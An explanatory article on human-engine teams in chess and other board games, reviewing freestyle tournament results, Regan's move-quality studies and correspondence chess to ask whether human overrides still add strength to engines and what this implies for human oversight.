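# Human-Engine Teams and Covert Engine Use in Board Games: Evidence on Human Oversight and Complementarity

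## Board games, engines and the questions they can answer

An engine is a computer program that evaluates positions in a board game and chooses moves. The best engines have been stronger than the best people at chess since the mid-2000s. They passed the best people at Go and at shogi, a Japanese relative of chess in which players can return captured pieces to the board, in about 2016 and 2017. People still play all three games, and many now play with the help of engines. In a human-engine team, also called a centaur, one or more people consult engines during a game and make the final choice of move. Other players secretly consult engines in events that forbid it. Records of both practices provide evidence on how much a person's judgment adds to a machine that is usually right, and on whether an outsider can tell from the moves alone that a machine chose them.

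### How an engine chooses a move

Regan's *Rating Computer Science Via Chess* divides a chess engine into three parts. One stores the position and generates the legal moves. Another, the evaluation, turns a position into a number, usually in hundredths of a pawn. A knight or bishop counts for 300 to 350 of these units, a rook for about 500 and a queen for 850 to 1,000, and the program adjusts the total for factors such as king safety. An evaluation of +1.00 means an advantage worth about one extra pawn.

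The third part is search. The engine examines its own legal moves, the opponent's replies, its answers to those replies, and so on to some depth. It evaluates the positions it reaches and works backwards, assuming each side picks its best move. A typical position has 30 to 40 legal moves, so the tree of possibilities soon becomes too large to examine in full. Alpha-beta pruning, which skips lines that cannot affect the final choice, cuts the effective number of branches at each step to about six. Searching less promising moves to a smaller depth brings that number below two, at the risk of missing a subtle move.

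Programmers used to write the evaluation by hand. DeepMind's AlphaZero, announced in 2017, instead used a neural network that learned to evaluate positions through self-play. It won 28 games and drew 72 in a 100-game match with Stockfish, then the strongest conventional engine. Stockfish, a free and open-source engine, now uses a neural network too. The Stockfish team trained the network for version 19, released in September 2026, on hundreds of billions of positions and measured a gain of up to 44 rating points over version 18.

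Many programs also display a win probability, or an expected score that counts a draw as half a win. Regan shows how evaluation and score are connected. In games between players of nearly equal rating, the share of points that a side goes on to win follows an S-shaped curve:

p = A + (1 − 2A) / (1 + e^(−Bv))

Here v is the evaluation, A is a small allowance for players who fail to win from winning positions, and B sets how steep the curve is. B was roughly 60% larger for strong grandmasters, rated in the 2600s, than for club players rated in the 1600s. An extra pawn is worth more to stronger players, so converting an evaluation into a probability requires knowing how strong the players are.

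### When engines passed people, and by how much

Deep Blue, a purpose-built IBM machine, beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov 3½–2½ in May 1997, but leading players drew three matches against commercial programs in 2002 and 2003. The last known human win against a top engine under normal tournament conditions came in November 2005, when Ruslan Ponomariov beat Fritz. A year later Deep Fritz, running on an ordinary commercial computer, beat the world champion Vladimir Kramnik 4–2, and nobody has staged a major match on level terms since. In 2009 a program running on a mobile phone won a tournament in Buenos Aires with nine wins and a draw.

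In Go, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016 and the top-ranked Ke Jie 3–0 in May 2017. In shogi, the program Ponanza beat Amahiko Sato, who held the Meijin title, 2–0 in the spring of 2017.

Chess players measure strength by Elo rating, named after the physicist Arpad Elo. Only differences between ratings carry meaning; FIDE (2023), the international chess federation, calls the scale itself arbitrary. If a player's rating is d points above the opponent's, the player's expected score per game is

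E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

For d = 200, the power of ten comes to 0.316, and E is 1/1.316, or just under 0.76. The stronger player should score about 76 points from 100 games. That could mean 76 wins and 24 losses, or 52 wins and 48 draws. FIDE uses printed tables, and its *Some comments on the Rating system* describes the formula as a close approximation to them. Real results differ slightly from the formula. At a gap of exactly 400 points the formula gives 90.9%, while ChessBase's *The Elo rating system* reports 836 games in which the favorites scored 88.2%.

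Magnus Carlsen led the human rating list in December 2026 with 2804, according to ChessBase's *FIDE ratings* (2026). CCRL, a group of volunteers who test engines against each other, rated Stockfish at about 3650 in November. Under the rating formula, the 846-point difference gives Carlsen an expected score of 0.8% against Stockfish.

That figure is rough, because engine ratings come from games between engines, which are not tied to the human rating system. Even among engines, a rating depends on the pool of games. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) gives Stockfish 18 a rating of 4093 in Fischer random chess, where the pieces start in shuffled order, and 3829 in a related variant. The exact gap hardly matters when it is this large, though, because FIDE's tables already round the favorite's expected score to 100% at 750 points, as ChessBase's *Why FIDE dropped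 the 400 point rule* explains.

Handicaps are another way to measure the engines' lead over humans. The Stockfish team estimated in 2020 that version 11 could break even against the human champion even if the champion had a thousand times as much thinking time. But in the same year the grandmaster David Smerdon beat the engine Komodo 5–1 when it started each game without one of its knights, so the engine's lead was worth less than a knight.

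### Where people and engines meet

Ordinary tournaments ban engines during play. A player who gets engine help anyway, from a hidden phone or an accomplice, is using undisclosed assistance, which is machine help that the user hides even though the rules forbid it or require the user to declare it. To detect it, officials search players and use statistics such as the z-score, which measures how far a player's results depart from those expected of an honest player with the same rating.

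Other events allow engines openly. In advanced chess, which Kasparov introduced in 1998, a single player uses engines to extend their own analysis. In freestyle chess, which developed separately, any mix of people and engines may enter a tournament and consult freely. Correspondence chess, in which players have days for each move and a game can last months, also permits engines under its international federation's rules.

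The most common use is preparation, in which professionals study openings with an engine at home and then play alone. These settings sometimes overlap. In a 2002 match against Deep Fritz, the rules let Kramnik adjourn any game that ran past 56 moves and analyze it overnight with a copy of the same program.

### Augmentation and synergy

People who say that a team "did better" can mean very different things by it. Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026), in *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, write P(X) for the performance of X, with H for the human, A for the artificial system and H+A for the two together:

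Augmentation = P(H+A) − P(H)

Synergy = P(H+A) − max(P(H), P(A))

Augmentation is how much a person's performance improves with the machine's help. Synergy, or complementarity in the strict sense, is how much better the team performs than whichever member is better alone.

Suppose that against the same opponent, a person scores 5%, an engine scores 50%, and the two as a team score 48%. Augmentation is 48 − 5 = +43 percentage points, and synergy is 48 − 50 = −2. In Elo terms, the person gains nearly 500 points by working with the engine, but the team is about 14 points weaker than the engine alone.

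Detecting these two effects also takes very different numbers of games. A dozen or so games each by the person and the team would reveal a difference of 43 points. To separate 48% from 50% by two standard errors, the team and the engine would each need to play about 2,000 games if six in ten were draws, and about 5,000 if none were. A single tournament can therefore easily demonstrate augmentation but will almost never establish a small synergy, whether positive or negative.

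Comparing assisted with unassisted people does not test for synergy unless somebody also runs the engine alone. When a study measures what people have learned from an engine, there may be no sensible engine-alone score to compare, in which case the study can establish augmentation at most. Little research addresses the question, even in chess. Of the 84 recent studies that Ciancarini and Pareschi mapped, only seven measured complementarity, and the mapping did not separate augmentation from synergy. They also cite a meta-analysis across many fields, which found augmentation on average but no average gain over the better member alone.

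### What an override can do

An override is a person's decision to replace the machine's choice with another. In a team with one engine, overriding is the only way a person can change the moves once the game has started, and so the only way they can make the team's play stronger or weaker from then on.

When the engine is much stronger than the person, its first choice is usually the best move or close to it, so a good override can gain little, while a bad one can lose the game. Suppose a successful override gains a fifth of a pawn on average and a mistaken one loses half a pawn. The person must then be right in five overrides out of seven to break even. Ciancarini and Pareschi call human intervention in these conditions an "asymmetric error channel" because the chances to improve the machine's choice shrink as it gets stronger, while the chances to spoil it remain.

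A player weaker than the engine can still help by overriding it, if they know where it goes wrong. Regan describes an endgame that perfect tables show to be a draw. A run of checks and captures leads to a calm-looking position in which White is the equivalent of six or seven pawns ahead. An engine that stops its search there will evaluate the position as winning for White. But after one quiet king move, Black attacks a bishop and a knight at once, wins one of them and draws. A person who spots the king move can reject the line even if they can't match the engine in other positions.

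Kramnik exploited a similar weakness to win two games of the 2002 match, playing conservatively for long-term advantages that were too far ahead for Fritz's search to find. Better engines have fewer such weaknesses, so players who gained points by habitually overriding their engines in 2002 could lose points by doing so now. People may instead contribute by choosing and tuning the engines, or by deciding which engine to trust when they disagree.

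### Strength and authority

Oversight is a person's ability to check a machine's decisions and to correct or stop them. A person can have this authority over a machine without adding to its strength. In the last game of a 2003 match against the program Deep Junior, Kasparov offered a draw and the program's human team accepted, which left the match tied. The team could make that decision without being better at chess than Deep Junior.

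People may want such authority for reasons that the score doesn't reflect. For example, a player who needs only a draw to win a tournament may reasonably turn down a risky move with a higher expected score. In the worked example, the team gives up two points to keep a person in charge. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what else the person protects, which no rating list measures.

Oversight requires more than the authority to veto a move, however. The person must also be able to tell good moves from bad ones. Frequent bad overrides are therefore a warning that the checking is poor, although negative synergy does not show that oversight is pointless.

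### Games as evidence

Few other activities let researchers examine these questions so cleanly. The rules are fixed, both players see the whole position, and the result of the game is not in dispute. A written record preserves every move, so anyone can check a decision years later with a stronger engine. For chess positions with seven or fewer pieces, 140 terabytes of exhaustive tables give the outcome with perfect play.

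In positions with more pieces, researchers have to judge moves with an engine, which can be circular. Regan cautions that a measure of move quality calibrated on the engine Rybka 3 is really a measure of similarity to Rybka 3. A study that graded overrides with the same engine the person had overruled, at the same settings, could never find that the person had improved on it. The game record alone also does not show which member of a team proposed a move, or whether a solitary player had help.

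Games also lack much of what makes oversight hard elsewhere. Chess players agree on what counts as winning, whereas a doctor and a patient may want different things from the same treatment. The chessboard shows every relevant fact, but a person in a hospital may know something that was never entered into the machine. Such knowledge can lead to good overrides that are not possible in chess, so evidence from games probably understates what people can contribute in this respect. It may overstate their contribution in another, because chess players can learn when an engine errs from quick and unambiguous results, while many professionals wait years for feedback or never get it. Mistakes also do less lasting harm in chess, where a player who loses a game drops some rating points and starts the next from a fresh board. Where harm is irreversible, a single failure can outweigh many small gains,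 and an average such as 48% against 50% does not show this.

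## Tournaments open to human-engine teams

Advanced chess began with a six-game match in León, Spain, in June 1998. Kasparov and the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov each had an hour per game and a computer running an engine. Kasparov (2010), in *The Chess Master and the Computer*, recalled hoping for the highest level of chess ever played. The match ended 3–3, although he had beaten Topalov 4–0 a month earlier in rapid games without computers. Kasparov attributed the difference to the engines, which caught tactical mistakes for both players and cancelled out his advantage in calculation.

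He may be right, but ten games are very few. If we ignore draws, a player with a steady 70% chance of winning each game would win four games in a row about 24% of the time, and at most three out of six about 26% of the time.

León hosted further advanced chess events until 2002. Viswanathan Anand won in 1999, 2000 and 2001, then lost to Kramnik in 2002. Both sides had engines, so the results compare assisted grandmasters with each other, not with an engine playing alone.

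### The freestyle events of 2005 to 2008

Freestyle chess came closer to that comparison because engines could enter without human partners. The PAL Group of Abu Dhabi sponsored eight large events between 2005 and 2008. The German magazine *Computer-Schach und Spiele* ran them on an internet chess server, so players call them the PAL/CSS events. Each side had 60 to 90 minutes per game, plus 15 to 30 seconds per move.

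Two amateurs from New Hampshire won the first event. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) gives their American ratings as 1685 for Steven Cramton and 1398 for Zackary Stephen, which are ordinary club ratings. They used three everyday computers and four engines: Fritz, Shredder, Junior and Chess Tiger. In the final they beat the grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov, who had computers and a colleague rated above 2600, by 2½–1½. Hydra, a supercomputer built for chess, had already been eliminated. Some onlookers suspected that a top grandmaster, perhaps Kasparov, was secretly helping the amateurs. Kasparov denied it and pointed out that the rules would have allowed such help.

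Kasparov drew an often repeated conclusion from this event. He wrote that weak players with machines and a better process had proved superior to a strong computer alone and, more remarkably, to strong players with machines and a worse process. By process he meant the amateurs' skill at "coaching" their computers to look deeply into positions.

A game from a later event illustrates such coaching. Nickel (2014), in *The Freestyle Battle 2014*, described a position in which Black, a human-engine team, could have won with a queen check. Several engines rated the check as no better than a draw, because the win depended on a rook sacrifice whose benefit came only about ten moves later. Black's human player trusted the engines and settled for a level endgame. In tests after the game, Stockfish took three minutes to find the check, and Houdini, another leading engine, took 80 minutes to show even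 a tiny advantage for Black. But when the tester entered the check and the next few obvious moves by hand, Stockfish found the sacrifice in about half a minute. A person can therefore help the engine without seeing the win, by suspecting that the check deserves a closer look and entering the next few moves.

### Did a better process win?

So there is a plausible way for weak players to get more out of their engines than strong players do, but it is much less certain that this explains the 2005 result.

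The final was only four games long. If two equal teams draw half their games, one will still win a four-game match outright almost three times in four. The amateurs also had to get through a qualifier and several rounds to reach the final, which is stronger evidence of skill than the final alone. Still, every tournament has a winner, and a surprising winner of a single event may have been lucky.

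The teams also brought their own equipment. Cramton and Stephen's score depended on their three computers, their choice of engines and how they used them, and nobody ran the same computers without the two players. Kasparov inferred that their process was better mainly from the fact that they won. They were also not a random pair of weak players, since people who enter freestyle tournaments tend to enjoy working with engines. Their ratings of 1685 and 1398 measure how well they played without engines.

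The later PAL/CSS events suggest that machines mattered too. Zorchamp, an entry from the United Arab Emirates, won the second event using Hydra, the machine that had failed in the first. Vasik Rajlich, who programmed Rybka, won the third and the sixth. Rybka became the dominant engine of the period, and Rajlich presumably knew better than anyone how to use it.

Nickel, a correspondence grandmaster who later directed freestyle events, wrote that people at the time answered "yes, but..." when asked if teams were better than engines. Teams did better overall, and their lead was clearer in round-robin events, where everyone plays everyone, than in open events with pairings announced at short notice. He attributed this to preparation, since a team that knows its next opponent can study that opponent's openings. If so, some of the human contribution was preparing to exploit a particular opponent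 before the game, which is different from correcting an engine's choices during play.

### Judging the moves

Tournament scores depend on the opposition, so Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, examined the moves themselves. His 2013 study, *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, used Stockfish 4 to analyze the games to a depth of 19. It compared 850 performances from the eight PAL/CSS events with 849 by engines playing alone. A performance was one entrant's moves in an event or in a ten-game stretch of a long match. Half of the engine performances came from computer championships held from 2005 to 2008, and half from matches run by CEGT, a group that tests engines.

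With numbers this even, teams would take about half of the top places in any ranking if they were no better than engines. In move matching, the share of moves that agree with an engine's first choice, teams took 8 of the top 10 places, 42 of the top 50 and 85 of the top 100. But they did not quite match the engines on average error, which measures how much worse each move was than Stockfish's preferred move. Regan traced this to the CEGT engines, which did much better on error than the other engines. CEGT gave its engines two hours for the first 40 moves, more time than the teams had.

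Regan, Biswas and Zhou (2014) found in *Human and Computer Preferences at Chess* that teams steered their games into more forcing positions, which probably explains how they could agree with Stockfish so much more often without making smaller errors. A position is forcing when one move is clearly better than the rest, and any strong player will usually find that move. The researchers used a statistical model, which Regan also uses to investigate cheating, to predict how often a player of a given strength would choose the engine's first move. For a player rated 3050, the prediction was 65.0% in positions from team games and 59.5% in positions from engine games. The same player would match the engine more often in the teams' positions without playing any better, so the figure of 85 places out of 100 partly reflects the teams' style.

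Regan had already removed another bias by replacing Rybka 3, the judge in an earlier version of the study, with Stockfish. Rybka 3 could have favored the many teams that had played with older versions of Rybka. In those years, Stockfish existed only as an ancestor called Glaurung.

The 2014 paper also converted move quality into estimated ratings. Regan and colleagues used three PAL/CSS finals from 2007 and 2008 for the teams, and CEGT games between seven of the strongest programs for the engines of those years. They added games from a 2013 engine championship to see how much engines had improved. Engine games tended to run much longer than team games, so they repeated the calculation without the moves after move 60.

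| Games | Estimated rating, all moves | Estimated rating, up to move 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Engines alone, 2007–08 | 2985 | 3056 |
| Teams, 2007–08 | 3106 | 3112 |
| Engines alone, 2013 | 3083 | 3096 |

Over all moves, the teams led the engines of their day by 121 points, nearly six standard errors. Up to move 60, they led by 56 points, about 2.6 standard errors. This is the best statistical evidence that teams once played better than engines alone, but the equipment was unequal here too. CEGT ran each engine on a single processor core, while Nickel describes four-core machines as a good standard for freestyle players in those years. The extra cores could explain a good part of the 56-point lead, though the engines also had longer thinking time, which would have reduced it.

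Regan and colleagues concluded that the difference "does not survive to today", because engines alone had reached about the same level by 2013. They compared the engines of 2013 with the teams of 2007 and 2008, which used much weaker engines. The comparison shows that five years of programming had made up for whatever people added, but a team with a 2013 engine might still have been better than that engine alone.

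Neither of Regan's analyses measures synergy directly, because nobody ran the teams' own engines and computers without the people. Regan used games from separate events, with different hardware and time limits, and graded them with a third engine.

### The same players with and without engines

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Changing Sources of Competitive Advantage*, Krakowski, Luger and Raisch (2023) identified 112 players with international ratings who had entered team or engine events, including PAL/CSS and Infinity Chess tournaments. They also collected the same players' conventional games from 2000 to 2017. In the engine events, the program chose every move, but a person selected and tuned the program and prepared its openings.

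Draws made up 39% of conventional games, 54% of team games and 77% of engine games. Games averaged about 40, 50 and 70 moves by each side, respectively. Players in team games also made far fewer serious mistakes, as judged by Stockfish 10, than the same people did in conventional chess, which is good evidence of augmentation.

In conventional games, an extra 183 rating points raised a player's chance of winning by about 22 percentage points. In team games, the player's chess rating had no detectable effect on winning and only a tiny one on losing. The engine's rating did not predict results either, perhaps because anyone could download a top engine cheaply or for free. The player's earlier record in team events did predict wins, with a record one standard deviation better raising the chance of winning a team game by 7.6 percentage points. In engine events, a better record in earlier engine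 events went with fewer losses, though that estimate rests on only 122 games.

This result may show only that past winners tend to win again, so Krakowski and colleagues also measured skill by the number of different engines a player had used in earlier tournaments. Players who had used more engines lost fewer team games. They also looked into the backgrounds of 20 tournament winners and found information on 12. Ten of the 12 had studied computer science, data science or software engineering. Only six had an official chess rating, and those six averaged 1994, well below master strength.

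These findings support half of Kasparov's conclusion. Once everyone has an engine, chess skill no longer seems to separate winners from losers. The study is less clear about what does. Its statistical models did not include hardware, so a player with a faster computer would have had a good past record and good later results, and would have looked skilled. A large library of opening analysis would have the same effect, although building one is arguably a skill.

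Selection is another difficulty. In 2005 the average rating was 2462 in team games and 2487 in conventional games, so the two groups of players were about equally strong. By 2014 the team average had fallen to 1928. Krakowski and colleagues think strong players left because their strength no longer helped them. They found the same pattern of results in the games from 2005 to 2008 alone, which partly addresses the selection problem but can't show how the strongest grandmasters would have done if they had spent years learning to work with engines.

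Like Regan's analyses, this one cannot measure synergy. It treats the formats as separate competitions, with teams playing teams and engines playing engines, so the average score in each is 50% however well or badly the entrants play. The draw rates don't measure synergy either. The rate was 77% in engine events and 54% in team events, but the difference may reflect weaker engines rather than mistakes added by people. The engine events all took place between 2014 and 2016, while the team events went back to 2005, when engines were much weaker.

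### Teams against engines in 2014

The closest thing to a direct test was the Freestyle Battle, a round-robin tournament to which the internet server Infinity Chess invited 30 players between February and April 2014. Each side had 90 minutes plus 15 seconds per move, and the prize fund was $20,000. Before each round, participants chose whether to play as a team or let an engine play automatically. Sixteen always played as teams, nine usually did, and only two always let an engine play automatically.

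After 18 of the 29 rounds, Nickel, the tournament's director, counted 96 games between teams and unaided engines. The teams had won 24, drawn 59 and lost 13, which gave them 53½ of the 96 points, or 55.7%.

However, the teams happened to have White, which moves first and has a small advantage, in 54 of the 96 games. Based on Nickel's figures, they scored 65% with White and 44% with Black. Weighting the colors equally lowers their score to 54.4%, a lead of about 30 rating points. With so few games, that is only about 1.5 standard errors above an even score, so it is quite possible that the teams had no advantage, and also possible that they had one of 60 points or more.

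The teams' lead also varied with the opponent. In 30 games against Cryptic, a private engine running on very powerful computers, the teams won four, lost four and drew the other 22. All of their extra wins over losses came from the 66 games against other engines, mostly Stockfish. Thirty games are too few to prove that Cryptic was harder to beat, but the result fits the suspicion that better hardware could replace whatever people added.

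Nickel thought the teams' advantage came mainly from the opening, because 20 of their 24 wins were with White and their edge nearly vanished without an opening advantage. *Portrait of Alvin Alcala*, a profile of the player who finished second, gives an example in which one of the automatic entries had already lost a game with the French Defense. Alcala expected the engine to play it again and prepared a line that he thought engines handled badly. Even a very strong engine can be predictable in this way if nobody changes its opening instructions between rounds.

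Human mistakes also lost teams points. *Ozymandia on the Importance of Blunders* (2014), by Juan Molina, who took part as Ozymandias, lists games decided by mouse slips, wrongly entered moves, premature resignations and the occasional engine bug. The Week in Chess' *Intagrand wins the Freestyle Battle 2014* (2014) reports that the English player Anson Williams and helpers finished first with 20½ points out of 29, and Alcala second with 19½. Molina estimated that without the accidents the top two would have been only 20 to 30 rating points ahead of the third-best performer. The teams' estimated lead over the engines is about the same size, so such accidents could easily have hidden or exaggerated it.

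In an early look at the moves from this tournament, Regan and colleagues also found that people still made the games more forcing. They did not find the improvement in quality over engines alone that they had found for 2007 and 2008.

In a small match that July, the grandmaster Daniel Naroditsky, using the 2008 engine Rybka 3, played Stockfish 5, which had no opening book. *Can A GM And Rybka Beat Stockfish?*, Naroditsky's account of the match, gives the engines' ratings as roughly 3050 and 3290. An engine rated 240 points lower should score about 20%, so Rybka alone could expect less than half a point from two games. Naroditsky and Rybka lost the first two games. These losses are weak evidence about synergy, since a human could add a good deal to a much weaker engine and still lose, but Naroditsky's notes on individual decisions show in more detail what can go wrong inside a team.

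In the opening game Naroditsky followed Rybka's first suggestion without thinking and lost a pawn for nothing, which he called the decisive mistake. Later he lost faith in the engine and rejected a pawn exchange that it correctly recommended. In the next game he correctly overrode Rybka's choice of pawn capture. He then defended a blocked position for some 40 moves and grew tired. Instead of waiting for Rybka to finish its analysis, he quickly played a pawn move that it had briefly rated best, and the move lost. A strong grandmaster with full authority over every move had trusted the engine too much, then too little, then too much again. Better chess knowledge would not obviously have prevented these errors.

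### The Ultimate Challenge of 2017

Infinity Chess held another $20,000 tournament in the spring of 2017, with more than 60 entries, about a third of them freestyle players. An engine called Zor finished first, and the best-placed human-engine team finished third.

In the forum thread *IC Ultimate Challenge Tour 2017*, Molina published performance figures for the games up to that point, changing some results where he judged that an accident had decided the game. Zor had 11½ points from 20 games and the best teams had 11, a difference well within the range of chance. About 89% of the games had been draws, which left little room for any entrant, with or without people, to stand out.

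The record also contains several games, identified by Molina, in which the server listed a team as an engine or an engine as a team. He later complained that the organizer had responded to his corrections by deleting all the team labels from the database. An exact count of team results against engine results would therefore be difficult to produce.

The participants disagreed about what had happened. Thomas Zipproth, who had entered with an engine and an opening library of his own, wrote that most wins came from mistakes in prepared openings or from games against a small group of weak entrants. Jef Kaan said he did better as a team because Stockfish still had positional flaws. At critical moments he consulted other engines and picked an aggressive move that fitted his intuition. Molina, posting as Ozymandias in *$20,000 ICUC*, accepted that a team plays better than an engine but called the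 gap between the best of each "negligible". He wrote that playing as a team had become "more a question of style than one of strength".

### When did the advantage end?

Estimates of when human-engine teams lost their advantage range from about 2008 to some time after 2017, and they rely on quite different evidence.

The economist Tyler Cowen wrote in his book *Average Is Over* that in freestyle chess, a competent person with a computer was stronger than the computer alone. In a November 2013 Marginal Revolution post, *What are humans still good for?*, he wrote that this had been true around 2008 in 90-minute games, but that 2013 or 2014 "may be another story". He based the 2008 date on Regan's data and his doubts about later years on a discussion among engine enthusiasts. Some of them thought that people no longer added anything in 90-minute games but still did when they had a day for each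 move.

Cowen's reasons for expecting a decline are more useful than the date. A person can notice where two engines disagree and have both search deeper, but serious disagreements become harder to find as engines improve. It also becomes harder to know which engine to trust once engines lose their well-known faults, such as misjudging blocked positions. Whether a person still helps therefore depends on the time available as well as the year, so no single date can be right for every form of chess.

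*Gwern about centaurs* (avturchin, 2018) quotes the independent writer Gwern Branwen as saying, more bluntly, that the team era lasted "barely a decade" in chess and a year at best in Go. The chess figure is hard to check without a starting date. Ten years after León is 2008, when teams were still ahead by Regan's figures, while ten years after the first PAL/CSS event is 2015. The Go figure rests on how quickly AlphaGo improved after its 2016 match with Lee Sedol, in which it lost one game through an error that a champion might have spotted. Gwern also argued that it should have been obvious that engines would keep improving. That is a good reason to expect the teams' advantage to end, but it doesn't show when it did. Gwern noted that the team tournaments had stopped some time before, which removed the best way of finding out.

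At the other extreme, Kasparov was still confident in 2017 that a team with a suitable operator could beat the best engine. He had no recent tournament result that showed this, and Zor's first place that spring neither supports nor refutes his claim.

The evidence fits a gradual decline in the teams' lead better than a sudden end. In games of an hour or two, the best teams were probably ahead of engines in 2007 and 2008, but unequal hardware makes it hard to estimate by how much. By early 2014 the lead was perhaps 30 points and may have been zero, and in 2017 it was too small to detect.

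That is a weaker claim than the common one that people now add nothing to a chess engine, or make it worse. Skeptics reasonably ask for clear evidence of the stronger claim. Published ratings won't provide it, because engines are usually rated on equal hardware, while teams have played in separate events on whatever computers they owned. A sensible team also need not be much worse than its engine, because the person can always play the engine's move. Such a team would do worse only through slips and wasted time. People become a real liability only if they override the engine too often, and how often they do so depends on the person as well as the engine.

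The opposite claim, that people still add a little, is just as hard to test. If nine games in ten are draws, a team would have to play about 1,000 games against the unaided engine, on identical hardware, before a score of 51% stood two standard errors above an even result. When Nickel counted, the Freestyle Battle had produced 96 games between teams and unaided engines, and those were on unequal hardware. Infinity Chess has since suspended its server, and no later tournament appears to have put teams and unaided engines together on equal terms. The tournament record therefore does not show whether the advantage fell to zero or only became too small to detect.

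## Correspondence chess, where engines remain legal

Some enthusiasts in a discussion Cowen followed thought people could still add something to an engine if they had a day for each move. Correspondence players have about five days. The International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) normally allows 50 days for every ten moves, so a world championship final lasts two years or more. The ICCF's rules for 2026 require every rated event to allow computers, and players also consult databases and endgame tables. The finals go back to 1950, and no other competition has such a long continuous record of people working with engines.

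### From +12 to +2

Hans Berliner won the fifth final, played from 1965 to 1968, with a score of +12 (twelve more wins than losses), three points ahead of the field. Jon Edwards, who later became world champion, won the North American Invitational with +9 as late as 1996. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (Edwards, 2023), he writes that publicly available engines were too weak at the time to influence play much.

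The winning margins then shrank. Marjan Šemrl won the 24th final, which began in 2009, with six wins and no losses, according to ICCF's *World Championship 24 Final*. Aleksandr Dronov won the 29th with three wins, according to ICCF's *World Championship 29 Final*, and Edwards won the 32nd with two. Nickel's *Correspondence Chess* (2015) gives figures for three of the finals in between.

| Final | Started | Games finished | Decisive games | Draw rate |
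|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24th | 2009 | 136 | 35 | 74% |
| 26th | 2010 | 135 | 25 | 81% |
| 27th | 2011 | 136 | 16 | 88% |
| 28th | 2013 | 121 | 12 | 90% |
| 29th | 2015 | 136 | 13 | 90% |
| 32nd | 2020 | 136 | 17 | 88% |

When Nickel counted, one game was still in progress in the 26th final and 15 in the 28th.

The 32nd final's apparent break from the trend is mostly due to one player, Steffen Bock, who lost 13 of its 17 decisive games. The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022) suggests that he forfeited nearly all of those losses, because the games stopped abruptly in satisfactory positions. Of the 120 games that did not involve Bock, only four were decisive, a draw rate of 97%.

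One of those four was the clerical error that made Edwards champion. Miroslav Michalek apparently registered the wrong move in a roughly level position, and Edwards won. Edwards's only other win was against Bock. The crosstable in Edwards (2023), *USA's Jon Edwards Wins the ICCF World Championship*, lists three more players with two wins and 14 draws, each of whom also beat Bock. The tie-break gave more credit for beating opponents who scored well. Michalek finished half a point above the other players those three had beaten, so Edwards won the tie-break by 68.25 to 68. Without the clerical error, he would have finished half a point behind them.

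Jouni (2023), in *ICCF World Championship 33 Final*, counted 55 draws and no wins in the next final by late November 2023. Dronov, one of the players, died on December 7. By the end of the month the table showed nine wins, apparently all from his unfinished games. Ten players eventually shared the title. The 34th final began in December 2024. Tani (2026), in *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*, told the ICCF in August 2026 that 54% of its games had finished, "unfortunately all in draws".

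### Draw rates below the final

Players reach the final through preliminaries, semi-finals and candidates' tournaments. Nickel's figures include 13 candidates' sections that began between 2011 and 2013, in which 81% of games were drawn, compared with 86% in the three finals he listed. The draw rate varied a good deal between sections, though. Two that started on the same day in 2012 had rates of 85% and 67.5%.

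The statistician Mark Glickman (2025) analyzed a far larger set of games in *Rating competitors in games with strength-dependent tie probabilities*, using 149,731 results from 2016 to 2022 in which the players' ratings differed by 50 points. The odds of a draw rose steadily with the players' average rating and leveled off slightly at the top, where about 95% of games are draws, far more than among lower-rated players. Glickman attributes the pattern mainly to the top players' use of powerful engines.

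Decisive games at lower levels may therefore come from people who use their engines less or less carefully, or from people who stop playing. ICCF results for one preliminary group that finished in early 2025 show 15 draws and six wins, all six against the same player. Another ICCF group had 14 draws and seven wins, six of them against a player who lost every game. Of the 30 games in the two groups that didn't involve either of those players, one was decisive.

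The ratings in these groups ranged from below 1400 to above 2400. One player rated 1938 drew with an opponent rated 2410, whose expected score under the Elo formula was about 94%. The lower rating may have been out of date, but we would expect results like this if an engine can bring a modest player close to the level of a strong one. In a US Chess forum thread about Edwards's title, Alex Relyea recalled a similar event with 54 draws and one decisive game. High draw rates now occur below the elite level too, although Glickman's data suggest that they are still less common there.

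### An idea beyond the engine's horizon

Edwards's game against Carlos Cruzado Duenas shows what a person could once add. By move 20 the players had reached a position from a 2014 opening book, which recommended that White castle. Castling led to an endgame in which White had an extra pawn and each side had a queen and a bishop, but the bishops moved on squares of opposite colors. White's bishop could never attack a dark square, so Black could block White's pawns on the dark squares and hold the draw. Engines of the time favored castling because of the extra pawn. They would have had to search beyond their horizon, the depth at which their search stopped, to find that White could not make progress.

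Edwards instead offered to exchange a pair of rooks, giving up the chance to castle. This led to an endgame he judged to be winning, in which each side kept a rook as well as a bishop. A rook can attack squares of either color, so a blockade is harder to hold. He won 56 moves later. He didn't have to calculate that far ahead, because he knew which kinds of endgame are drawn and which can be won.

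In 2017 Edwards beat Evgeny Lobanov, the reigning Russian correspondence champion, with a bishop move that engines rated poorly, even after days of analysis, because it seemed to lose a knight. But when Edwards entered the next few moves by hand, up to a bishop sacrifice against Black's king, the engine evaluated the position as winning for White. He had written a book about that type of sacrifice, so he had reason to examine moves that the engine didn't. Freestyle players guided their engines in much the same way.

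Edwards thinks that neural-network engines have largely ended such wins. This is plausible, since a network trained to recognize blocked positions can identify one without searching to the end of the game. He also points out that everyone now has the same huge opening databases and endgame tables, which makes it harder to out-research an opponent. When he checked his old correspondence games with the new engines, he found serious errors in almost all of them. He does not report how a current engine evaluates the rook move against Cruzado Duenas, which would be the most direct test of his explanation.

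### The case that people still matter

Edwards is also the best-known defender of the human role. In his magazine account of the championship, he argues that engines remain poor at long-term planning when the pawns are locked, especially as the opening gives way to the middlegame. He therefore advises players to steer toward such positions and avoid forcing lines, in which the opponent's engine will easily find a draw. When an engine rates moves almost equally, he thinks the person should choose between them using knowledge of earlier games with the same pawn structure.

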